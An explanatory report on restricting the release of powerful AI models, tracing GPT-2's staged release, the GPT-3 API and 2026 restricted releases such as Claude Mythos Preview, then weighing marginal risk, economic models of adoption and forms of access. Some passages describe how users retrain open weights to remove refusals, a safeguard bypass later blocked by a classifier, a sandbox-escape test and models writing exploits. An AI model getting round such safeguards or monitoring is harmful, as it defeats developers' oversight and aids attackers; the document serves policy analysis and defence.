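# Restricting the release of powerful AI models: methods, arguments and the effect on training returns

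## What restricted release is and how it began

Restricted release means limiting who may use an AI model, or which version they may use, because its developer thinks wider access would be dangerous. It mainly applies to frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A developer may keep such a model to itself, sell it only to customers it has checked, or widen access in steps over weeks or months. The usual alternative is general availability, where any customer who accepts the ordinary terms can use the model.

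A developer's ability to restrict a model depends on who holds its weights, the numbers the model learns in training, which are stored as a file. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run and alter the model, and nobody can recall copies that other people already have. While the file stays on the developer's servers, the developer decides whose requests to answer and can stop answering them.

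### The range of release choices

Developers have several options for releasing a model between "open" and "closed", the two labels AI researchers often use. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the systems announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access. Solaiman worked at Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable models.

The closed end of her scale is internal use, where only the developer's own staff and systems can run the model. One of her examples is Gopher, a language model that DeepMind described but did not release. Staged release comes next, followed by hosted access, where people type into a web page or chat window, as with ChatGPT. The next step is access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model on the developer's servers. Offering this without releasing the weights is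 called API-only deployment. Downloadable models, now usually called open-weight models, are more open still, because anyone may download their weights. A fully open system also includes its training data, code and documentation. One example is BLOOM, which more than 1,000 researchers built together.

Staged release moves a model along this scale. The developer opens the model to successively larger groups, or in successively stronger versions, and makes a new decision between stages. Vetted access, which limits use to people or organisations the developer has checked and approved, can apply at different points on the scale, including a chat page, an API or a download. Solaiman considers vetting unreliable for downloads because researchers pass files to one another. She cites Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first hosted, intending to publish the weights later. The weights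 leaked after 12 days.

More open releases let outsiders study and audit a system more thoroughly, but they give the developer less control over misuse. When releases are more closed, a few rich companies decide who benefits. Solaiman found that language model releases had gradually become more closed since 2019, and that most of the open models had fewer than six billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Caution may explain some of this trend. Another reason may be that large companies were building most of the powerful models and had commercial reasons to keep them private.

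The theory behind the middle of the scale comes from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, observed that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Earlier debate about "publication norms" had focused on which information to share and which to conceal. He thought that choosing what to share could never separate good uses from bad ones, because a user either knows too little to run the software or knows enough to do anything with it. Microsoft researchers had run into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but users who found substitute code online could use it without restriction, while the rest could not use it at all.

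Structured access means letting people use an AI system without giving them what they would need to rebuild it. Shevlane divides the measures this requires into two groups. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. They include checks on customers and safeguards, which make a model refuse dangerous requests or let its operator block them. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing those measures. The two groups depend on each other. For example, if a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests but then publishes the weights, a user can retrain the model until it complies. Shevlane responds to the objection that structured access gives power to AI companies by suggesting that outside bodies or regulators could make the decisions about access.

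### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a research laboratory that sold no products, announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word on 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. Given an opening, it could write about a page of mostly coherent prose. About half its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects, but it did badly on technical ones. Researchers in the field normally published their models, but OpenAI published only a much smaller version with a technical paper and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

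*Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. People could already do all of these by hand, but OpenAI worried that a model would make them easy enough to do at scale. It called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other groups could reproduce the work, but hoped that withholding the model would reduce the number who did so at first and give researchers time to discuss the consequences.

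In May OpenAI gave the approach its name, staged release, and began publishing larger versions.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Large sets of sample outputs from all four sizes, to help others study detection and bias |
| August | 774 million | A model legal agreement for sharing unreleased models, and a report on the process |
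| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI's earlier posts list the same three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. The November date comes from Synced (2019), a technology news site.

OpenAI said that in making its May decision, it considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size of the model, how much human editing that took, how soon others would replicate the model, what uses had appeared in public, and how strong the demand was for harmless uses. Between stages, it also shared the larger models with outside researchers. A group at Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text, one at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at use by extremists, and teams at the universities of Oregon and Texas worked on bias and detection.

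In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers in the Cornell research had found GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. The result bore on whether GPT-2's text was dangerous at all, and OpenAI said findings like this made it more cautious. By November the researchers had scored each size of the model for credibility out of ten: 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the largest. These scores measured only how much more dangerous the full model would be than the version already in circulation. Because the difference was so small, OpenAI became more inclined to release the full model.

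The Middlebury group showed that extremists could adapt the model. The researchers trained it further on four sets of ideological writing (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist), and the resulting versions produced synthetic propaganda for each ideology. Detecting generated text remained an unsolved problem. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, but the detector it published with the final model caught about 95% of the full model's text.

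OpenAI reported "no strong evidence" that GPT-2 had been misused. It had seen some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It conceded in November that it could not be aware of every threat. Five years later, in a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) said the absence of misuse had given it the confidence to publish the full weights. The evidence for that absence is weaker than the comment suggests, because OpenAI could not see what people did with the smaller versions they ran on their own machines, and spammers had no reason to reveal what they were doing.

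### How critics answered

Much of the academic reaction in February was hostile. According to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), many researchers thought the model was nothing special and the secrecy was a way of getting publicity. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, took the decision more seriously. To judge what withholding the model would achieve, he estimated the cost of training one like it. GPT-2 had about ten times the parameters of its predecessor, which OpenAI had trained on eight graphics processors in a month, so eighty processors should train GPT-2 in the same time. Renting an eight-processor server cost about $5,300 a month, so ten servers would cost roughly $50,000, and perhaps double that with trial and error.

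Howard reasoned that, with replication costing $100,000, withholding the model would delay others by a couple of months or more. He thought the delay was worthwhile because computer security has a similar custom of warning the people affected by a flaw before publishing its details. But the cost would not stop the actors he feared most, foreign governments running disinformation campaigns, while it would stop small groups that might otherwise study the model and build defences. He ended by saying he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

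Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, argued for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. He argued that society has to keep destructive technologies away from most people, but that deceptive ones lose much of their force when everybody knows they exist. His example was Photoshop, which any teenager can use and which he said has done little lasting harm. He also found OpenAI's showcase sample of the model's writing unconvincing, since it described unicorns with one horn and, a sentence later, with four. If OpenAI believed a delay was necessary, he wanted it to commit to a release date.

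The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued against release because faking media had never been so easy and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. That is a fair reply to the Photoshop comparison, because a forger with Photoshop still has to make each picture himself. Zhang's distinction also applies differently now, because developers in 2026 worry chiefly about models that break into computers, and public awareness does not repair a software flaw.

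*OpenGPT-2*, published by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues in August 2019, described how two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling had trained their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. They adapted published code from Grover, a similar model, rebuilt the training data from links on Reddit, and used about $50,000 of cloud computing, close to Howard's lower figure. On most standard tests, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's. They then published the weights, arguing that many others could do the same and that such models were the best available way to detect machine-written text.

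OpenAI released the full GPT-2 more than two months after an equivalent had become public. It acknowledged that other groups had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to its schedule to provide a test case of a complete staged release. Withholding the model had delayed public access to an equivalent by around six months, somewhat longer than Howard's minimum. Nobody knows whether the delay prevented any harm, because no serious misuse became known before or after the copy appeared.

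OpenAI's defenders valued the restricted release more for the precedent it set than for the protection it offered. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one. Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI, which had itself released a model, Grover, in stages. In the same article, he applauded OpenAI's intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

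### GPT-3 and the paid API

On 11 June 2020 OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, through an API and kept the weights private. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API over publication. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so expensive to run that hardly anyone except larger companies could have used the weights. And unlike publication, an API let OpenAI respond to misuse, because it could start with few users, broaden access over time and cut off anyone who caused harm.

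The service opened as a private trial, free for two months according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). OpenAI approved customers individually and reviewed each application before it went live. Reviewers asked who the end users were and how open-ended the product was, since an application that let anyone generate large amounts of text on any subject was the easiest to abuse. Customers could lose access for spam, harassment or covert political campaigning.

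With GPT-2, OpenAI had chosen between giving the model away and withholding it, and neither brought in money. The API served both safety and commercial purposes, because controlling access lets a company block spammers and charge customers. Shevlane, who treats GPT-3 as an early example of structured access, notes that the motives were partly commercial. Since then, outsiders have found it hard to tell how much of a developer's reluctance to publish weights comes from caution. Selling access also means that a developer loses a sale when it turns a customer away for safety reasons, which was not the case in 2019.

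OpenAI had no sales to lose when it withheld GPT-2 for nine months in 2019, since it calls its later API its "first product". It lost goodwill among researchers, over a model that outsiders could retrain for about $50,000. By May 2026 Anthropic, a rival developer, had reported a run rate of $47 billion, according to the news site AICV (2026). A run rate is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so this is nearly $130 million a day. Restricting a new model puts only part of that revenue at risk, because customers keep paying for older models, but even a small part is far more than OpenAI had at stake with GPT-2.

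### The restricted releases of 2026

Staged release had changed its meaning by then. OpenAI staged GPT-2 by size and published weights at every step. The leading developers now generally keep the weights of their strongest models and stage access by customer, or by how many safeguards they leave switched on. Their main stated fear has moved from faked text to cyberattack: Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Governments have entered the process as well, and in June 2026 a US order forced Anthropic to take two models offline for a time, as Fortune (2026) reported. The year's main restricted releases were these:

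- 7 April: Claude Mythos Preview, for the partners in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and over 40 other organisations.
- Early June: Claude Fable 5, generally available with safeguards, and Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as the same model with some safeguards lifted, for vetted partners.
- 26 June: GPT-5.6, for around 20 companies with government approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).
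- 3 September: GPT-6 Astra, first for organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).
- 28 October: Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, open only to selected users when the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its index.

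## Deciding whether a model should be held back

Withholding a model makes sense only if the harm this prevents outweighs the benefits people lose. A developer has to estimate both before the public has used the model. Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is an unusually well documented case.

### What the tests of Mythos Preview found

Anthropic was concerned about two related skills: finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use) and writing exploits (code that uses those flaws to break in). Its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding vulnerabilities but could hardly ever exploit them.

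Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic compared the two models on flaws in the Firefox 147 browser that Mozilla had since repaired (*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026). They also ran both models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst failure each model could cause, from a simple crash to complete control of the program. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its technical report on the model, adds results from CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw from a short description. In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues added ExploitGym, a university-led test that requires a working exploit within two hours (*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*).

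| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147: working exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Open-source projects: programs fully taken over | 0 | 10 |
| CyberGym: share of 1,507 flaws reproduced | 67% | 83% |
| ExploitGym: exploits for 898 known flaws | 15 | 157 |

The difference is modest on CyberGym, which only requires the model to reproduce a flaw, and very large on tests where it has to write an exploit. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, which suggests that other developers' models will also gain it as they improve.

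The Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines a web page's code, so the exploits would not have taken over an ordinary user's computer. Almost every success also relied on the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. It could exploit four different bugs in all, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for flaws that nobody had reported, and found them in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. An attacker could use it to crash machines over the internet. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

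The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, it was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. No staff or software defended the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. An early version of the model failed two outside tests that Anthropic reported, one on a simulated industrial control system and one that required breaking out of a properly configured, fully patched sandbox.

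Anthropic gave these cyber skills as its main reason for not making the model generally available. Through Project Glasswing, it offered access to organisations that maintain important software, on terms that allowed only cybersecurity work. Anthropic made this decision at its own discretion, not under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the published rules that tie its precautions to the risk of catastrophe. Under those rules, it judged that catastrophic risk remained low, and that the risk from new biological and chemical weapons would have stayed low even after a general release. The policy therefore would not have helped a customer or investor predict the decision.

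### The case for restriction

Few people can write exploits for well-protected software, and their time is expensive. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a program overnight and had a working exploit in the morning. Carlini and colleagues report that the model took less than a day to write an exploit that gives an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine, at a cost of under $2,000. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos* that selling the model to anyone with a credit card would have given attackers unknown flaws in nearly all the world's software. He contrasts this with GPT-2, which OpenAI held back without knowing what people might do with it.

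An alternative is to sell the model with safeguards. In April, Anthropic did not have safeguards it trusted for this, and planned to try new ones first on a less dangerous Opus model. In June it released Claude Fable with safeguards, having developed it to release abilities of this level more broadly, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the current restricted model. So the original decision was not only whether to release the model, but also how long to wait for adequate safeguards.

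A developer that releases a model too early may be unable to repair the damage. Nobody can recall open weights, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that their developer also permanently loses the ability to monitor users or improve safeguards. A model behind an API is easier to withdraw, but the developer may still be unable to undo the harm it has caused. If criminals used the model for a month to collect exploits, they would still have those exploits after the developer cut off access, and nobody could recover the data they had stolen.

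The third argument is that defenders need time. When Anthropic announced the model, software maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. People check the most serious reports before sending them to maintainers, and Anthropic waits up to 135 days after reporting a flaw to publish the details. Once a repair is released, users still have to install it, and until they do, an attacker can study the published change to find the flaw and exploit it. Turning a repair into an exploit this way used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks per bug. Mythos Preview did it faster and with no human help, starting from only a public bug number and a reference to the corrected code.

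Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most in the long run. They cite the precedent of fuzzers, tools that feed programs huge numbers of random inputs to make them crash. Some security specialists feared that fuzzers would help attackers. Fuzzers did help them, but software projects now routinely use these tools to find bugs before attackers do. Restriction is meant to cover the period before defenders have adopted the new tools, and it can only work if they use that time to fix bugs.

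### The case against restriction

The most immediate objection was that rivals would soon match the model. Anthropic had expected other companies to need six to 18 months to match it, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). By the end of April, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same 32-step attack in two of ten attempts. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The security writer Schneier noted in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) that GPT-5.5 was generally available.

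Later tests showed a larger gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview. Several tests were also too easy to separate the two models. Epoch combined about 15 cyber tests into one index, on which the version Anthropic gave to partners was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit writing, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The partner version also completed a second AISI attack simulation in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

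Open-weight models have mattered more, because no company can refuse their users' requests. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that they were already so useful for attacks that restricting Mythos made little difference. That conclusion was premature in July. AISI found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was about level with Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, and Opus 4.6 had produced only two Firefox exploits. The same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, placed Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, significantly below the frontier.

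The argument became much stronger in November, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, on three new simulated networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's cyber tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). An unrestricted equivalent therefore appeared roughly seven months after Mythos Preview was announced. That is longer than Anthropic's 135-day limit for disclosing a flaw, so maintainers had time to repair much of what Mythos Preview found early on. They could not have done so by the time AISI published its results for GPT-5.5, about three weeks after the announcement.

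Restriction also shuts out defenders. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes access as limited to a few major technology companies, though Anthropic had also admitted over 40 other organisations and later added about 150 more. A hospital or small software company outside the programme faces the same attackers without access to the model. Anthropic's best answer is that its public models were already good at finding bugs, which is the help defenders need most. Opus 4.6 had found 112 bugs in Firefox, all of them real, and turned up serious flaws almost everywhere the researchers looked. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore hindered attackers, who need exploits, more than defenders, who mainly need to know what to repair.

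Epoch's evidence mostly supports this. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools. Other partners reported larger benefits, and their reports of serious vulnerabilities rose sharply. But they also had up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for that money. Excluded defenders lost a way to confirm that suspected bugs are real and judge how urgent they are, because a model that can write an exploit can help with both. That help saves time for small teams with many reports.

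Outsiders also find it harder to study a model they cannot use. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that some of their claims are difficult to verify, because describing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. They published cryptographic fingerprints of their documents instead. When they release a document, anyone can check that it existed in April, but until then nobody can use the fingerprint to tell whether the contents are true. The confusion over which version of Mythos Preview testers had compared with GPT-5.5 lasted into June, and wider access would probably have cleared it up sooner.

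Anthropic did allow some scrutiny of Mythos Preview. It published a long system card and gave the model to AISI and to two independent evaluators, METR and Epoch AI. For the ExploitBench test, Anthropic ran its own models and gave the full records to the test's creators, Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, to verify. They confirmed that Mythos Preview could use 21 of 41 known flaws in the engine behind the Chrome browser to run code of its choice. No other model could do this with even one of the flaws under the same conditions. This is good evidence of what the model can do, but weaker evidence about everyday failures and unexpected uses, which a few chosen testers are likely to miss.

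Another objection is that restriction concentrates power. The developer keeps a tool that can break into most of the world's software and decides who else may have it. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic could in theory have used the exploits itself. Defenders of restriction can reply that a general release would have given the same power to criminals and hostile governments, and that partners may use the model only for defence. But Anthropic both wrote and enforces those terms. Shevlane's proposal to let outside bodies decide on access is a better answer, though it would give those bodies power. A developer that uses a withheld model internally has the same advantage over outsiders, whatever its reason for withholding it.

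Some observers suspected that the restriction was marketing. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* accepts that the caution may be justified but sees part of it as a publicity stunt, and notes that a company in the lead loses little by waiting. Calling a product too dangerous to sell advertises it, and a company short of computing capacity might also want to limit customers. Outsiders can't easily establish the motive, but they can check the claim of danger separately. AISI, ExploitBench and Epoch all found a real advance in writing exploits, but the evidence for a leap in finding vulnerabilities is much weaker. Buyers and regulators should therefore give more weight to the claim about writing exploits, whatever Anthropic's motive.

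### Marginal risk

Many of these disagreements are about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow. OpenAI reasoned this way in 2019 when it compared the full GPT-2 with the smaller version already in circulation. A very dangerous model can have a low marginal risk if an equally dangerous one is freely available.

The following example uses invented figures. Suppose criminals cause $100 million of damage a month with existing tools, and would cause $160 million a month if a new model were sold to anyone. After one month, a rival starts selling a similar model with imperfect safeguards. After seven months, someone publishes an open-weight equivalent.

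| Period | Monthly damage if the developer withholds | Monthly damage if it releases | Marginal risk per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | $100 million | $160 million | $60 million |
| Months 2 to 7 | $130 million | $160 million | $30 million |
| From month 8 | $160 million | $160 million | $0 |

Withholding the model for seven months prevents $240 million of damage: $60 million in the first month and $30 million in each of the next six. If legitimate users would have gained $40 million a month from the model, withholding it is worthwhile only in the first month, because after that their lost gains exceed the damage prevented.

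Safeguards that prevented three quarters of the extra damage would change the result. A release in the first month would then add only $15 million of harm while users gained $40 million, so the developer should release the safeguarded version at once. This is the reasoning behind selling Fable to everyone and reserving Mythos for vetted users, and it depends on the safeguards working about as well as the developer thinks.

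A rival's model also lowers marginal risk less if the rival has effective safeguards. GPT-5.5 was on general sale, but OpenAI could still block requests and close accounts, so criminals could not rely on using its full ability. They do not face these restrictions with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Estimates of how long open-weight models take to catch up are therefore especially useful. In July, AISI estimated the delay at four to seven months for cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure using Epoch's index.

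In the example, marginal risk falls to zero while damage rises from $100 million to $160 million a month. Releasing the new model adds no damage only because the damage is happening anyway. If several developers judge releases by marginal risk, each may release a slightly stronger model because the others' models are nearly as dangerous. After a few rounds, attackers have much better tools, although no single release added much. A regulator that looks at one release at a time would miss the cumulative increase.

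Marginal risk also leaves out the repairs that defenders make during the delay. Suppose they fix enough flaws in those seven months that damage from month eight onward is $145 million a month instead of $160 million. The delay then saves another $15 million a month for as long as the repairs matter, even though an open-weight equivalent is available. For Mythos Preview, this may have been the larger benefit, since Anthropic expected from the start that others would catch up.

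Developers have to repeat this assessment for each new model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has removed most of the marginal risk from Mythos 5's cyber skills, but Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, which it still reserves for vetted organisations. Mythos 5.2 scores 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete cyberattacks, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. A developer that keeps improving its models may always have one worth restricting, even as the case for restricting its older models weakens.

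### Two economic models of waiting

A marginal risk assessment treats the harms as known, but a developer also has to decide how much to find out about them before releasing the model. Economists disagree about whether waiting helps. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, favour gradual adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that faster adoption can be better when people discover the harms only through use.

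Acemoglu and Lensman imagine an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. There is some probability that the new technology will cause a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have switched cannot go back, and the damage is larger the more capable the technology has become. A planner acting for society as a whole should switch a sector when:

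αN − O > μλη [ O / (ρ − g₀) + (δ − α)N / (ρ − g₁) ]

O and N stand for the quality of the old and new technologies, g₀ and g₁ for their growth rates, and ρ for the rate at which the planner discounts the future. α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, and δ measures how much damage it would do there. The left side is what the sector gains now by switching. The right side is the expected loss, which is the current rate at which a disaster might arrive (μλ), times the chance of being unable to switch back (η), times the value of the lost output and lasting damage.

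Each year without a disaster makes the planner a little more confident, so μ falls and more sectors switch, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Acemoglu and Lensman's example begins with a 20% probability of disaster and an average wait of 20 years if one is coming. After 20 quiet years, the probability is still about 8%. They also assume that half the sectors using the technology could not switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. Faster growth slows adoption because it increases the eventual damage, while a short delay gives up little compared with the large benefits still to come.

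In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Their remedies include taxes on use and a "regulatory sandbox", a policy unrelated to software sandboxes, which lets low-damage sectors use the technology but makes high-damage sectors wait until it has proved relatively safe.

The result depends on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that people become better informed over time, however little they use the technology. They think that people can recognise many kinds of misuse without widespread adoption, but they accept that people might learn more from early use. They also say that faster adoption can be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

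Gans calls their assumption "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing. His model has two periods, and the planner chooses what share of the economy, x, adopts AI in the first. If AI is harmful, the planner discovers the harm before the second period with probability x, and so learns nothing if no one adopts AI. If no harm appears, the planner's estimate of the probability of harm falls from μ to μ(1 − x) / (1 − μx).

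Take a benefit of 1 per period and a damage of 4 if AI turns out harmful, with the second period counting for 90% of the first. Suppose also that a laboratory would detect real harm half the time. The best first-period adoption is then:

| How people learn, and whether they can undo adoption | 20% chance of harm | 27% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| They learn nothing in time | 100% | 0% |
| Through use, reversible | 100% | 100% |
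| Through use, irreversible | 69% | 45% |
| In a laboratory, irreversible | 0% | 0% |

At a 27% chance of harm, full adoption loses 0.08 on average in the first period, because 1 − 0.27 × 4 = −0.08. But there is a 73% chance that AI proves harmless and produces a benefit of 1 in the second period, which is worth about 0.66 today. If it proves harmful, the planner stops using it. Trying it is therefore worthwhile even for a planner who expects a small loss at first. With these figures it remains worthwhile up to a 39% chance of harm. (The January 2024 draft prints a higher limit, but this is the one that follows from its formula for the payoff.)

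If adoption is irreversible, a trial is riskier and the planner adopts only partly. In the laboratory case, the planner waits one period and then adopts fully if the laboratory has found nothing. The same chance of harm can thus justify full adoption, partial adoption or none, depending on how people learn and whether they can stop.

Acemoglu and Lensman's economic model applies best to publishing open weights, because publication can't be undone. It also supports releasing an AI model for one type of use at a time, with the most dangerous uses last. Anthropic's current arrangement resembles the sandbox they describe. Anyone can use Fable for ordinary work, but safeguards limit its cyber and biological abilities, which vetted organisations can get through Mythos. Anthropic also learned a great deal about Mythos Preview from laboratory tests, because it measured the model's ability to write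 exploits before any customer had access.

Gans's model fits staged release through an API, where a developer can begin with a small group, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if necessary. Laboratory tests cannot show how many criminals will use a model or how quickly customers will find ways round its safeguards, and how much an early release reveals about these questions depends on who the users are. A release to vetted security teams shows how well the model helps defenders but reveals little about criminals, because the vetting is designed to keep them out. A general release with safeguards provides more evidence about misuse. Anthropic's plan to try its new safeguards first on a weaker Opus model would provide such evidence at lower risk.

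The staged release of GPT-2 shows what can go wrong with learning by doing. OpenAI could not take back a version once it was released, or see how people used their copies. The planner in Gans's model is reassured when no bad news arrives, which is reasonable only if harm would have been noticeable.

Gans's model represents time for repairs as a reduction in damage. If defenders fixed enough software to reduce the damage from 4 to 3, a planner who could learn nothing would adopt at up to a 33% chance of harm, compared with 25% before. Gans finds that reducing the damage can also make learning through use less valuable, because there is less damage to avoid.

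In both models, one planner controls how quickly everyone adopts the technology. Anthropic never had that control. It could decide when customers got Mythos Preview, but OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 within weeks, and anyone has been able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro since November.

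## Choosing the form of access

A developer that decides to restrict a model must also choose how people will access it. It can offer the model through an API and keep the weights private, admit only vetted customers, sell one model with two levels of safeguards, build a weaker or narrower product, or publish the weights after a delay. The choice determines what the developer can see and block, whether it can change its mind later, and what honest customers give up.

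Developers can combine these forms. Anthropic keeps Mythos on servers that it or its cloud partners run, and it vets everyone who uses the model directly. It sells the same model to the public under the name Fable, with more safeguards. It also offers a code-scanning product that runs on Mythos.

### How API access allows monitoring and withdrawal

Every request to an API-only model passes through servers the developer controls:

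1. The customer's software sends a prompt, along with a key that identifies the account.
2. The server checks the account and screens the prompt.
3. The model computes its answer on the server, where the developer can also inspect the model's internal activity.
4. The server screens the answer, then returns or blocks it, and can keep a copy of the exchange.

The developer can intervene at any of these points by rejecting a key, blocking a subject, adding a filter or replacing the model with a safer version. Once the server stops responding, the customer can no longer use the model.

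After a developer releases a model's weights, users can run the model on their own computers. Their prompts and the model's answers never reach the developer, who therefore can't monitor use or shut off access. Users can also delete any filter that comes with the weights. Shevlane mentions ways to protect a model on users' machines, such as disguising its contents or making it resist retraining. He still prefers that the developer host the model, because users then have no copy to alter.

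Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how, on 12 June, US export controls barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality as requests arrived, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocked over 99% of attempts to use a bypass that Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic could not have suspended access or imposed the classifier if it had published the models' weights. But a developer can target a withdrawal only as precisely as it can identify its customers, so honest customers who build products on an API have to accept that it may stop working overnight.

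API access does not prevent every leak. The developer cannot recall an exploit it has supplied, or the answers a rival has collected for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities cheaply. Attackers also steal business customers' credentials, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), so a request from a trusted account may come from a criminal. Thieves could also take the weights. Anthropic judged in June that a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, though it did not think such states were making this a priority.

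### The forms compared

| Form | What the developer can see | What it can block, change or revoke | What can still leak | What honest customers lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API-only deployment | Requests and answers, for as long as it keeps them | Any request, any account or the whole model | Past answers; stolen weights | Some privacy, and certainty that the model will stay available |
| Vetted access | The same, plus who the customer is | The same, customer by customer | Misuse by an approved person or a thief with their credentials | The whole model, if they are not approved |
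| One model, two levels of safeguards | The same as with an API | Dangerous subjects for the public; extra permissions for vetted users | Answers from users who get round the safeguards | Harmless requests that look dangerous |
| Narrower product | What customers submit and what the product returns | Everything outside the product's task | The product's results | The freedom to use the model for other work |
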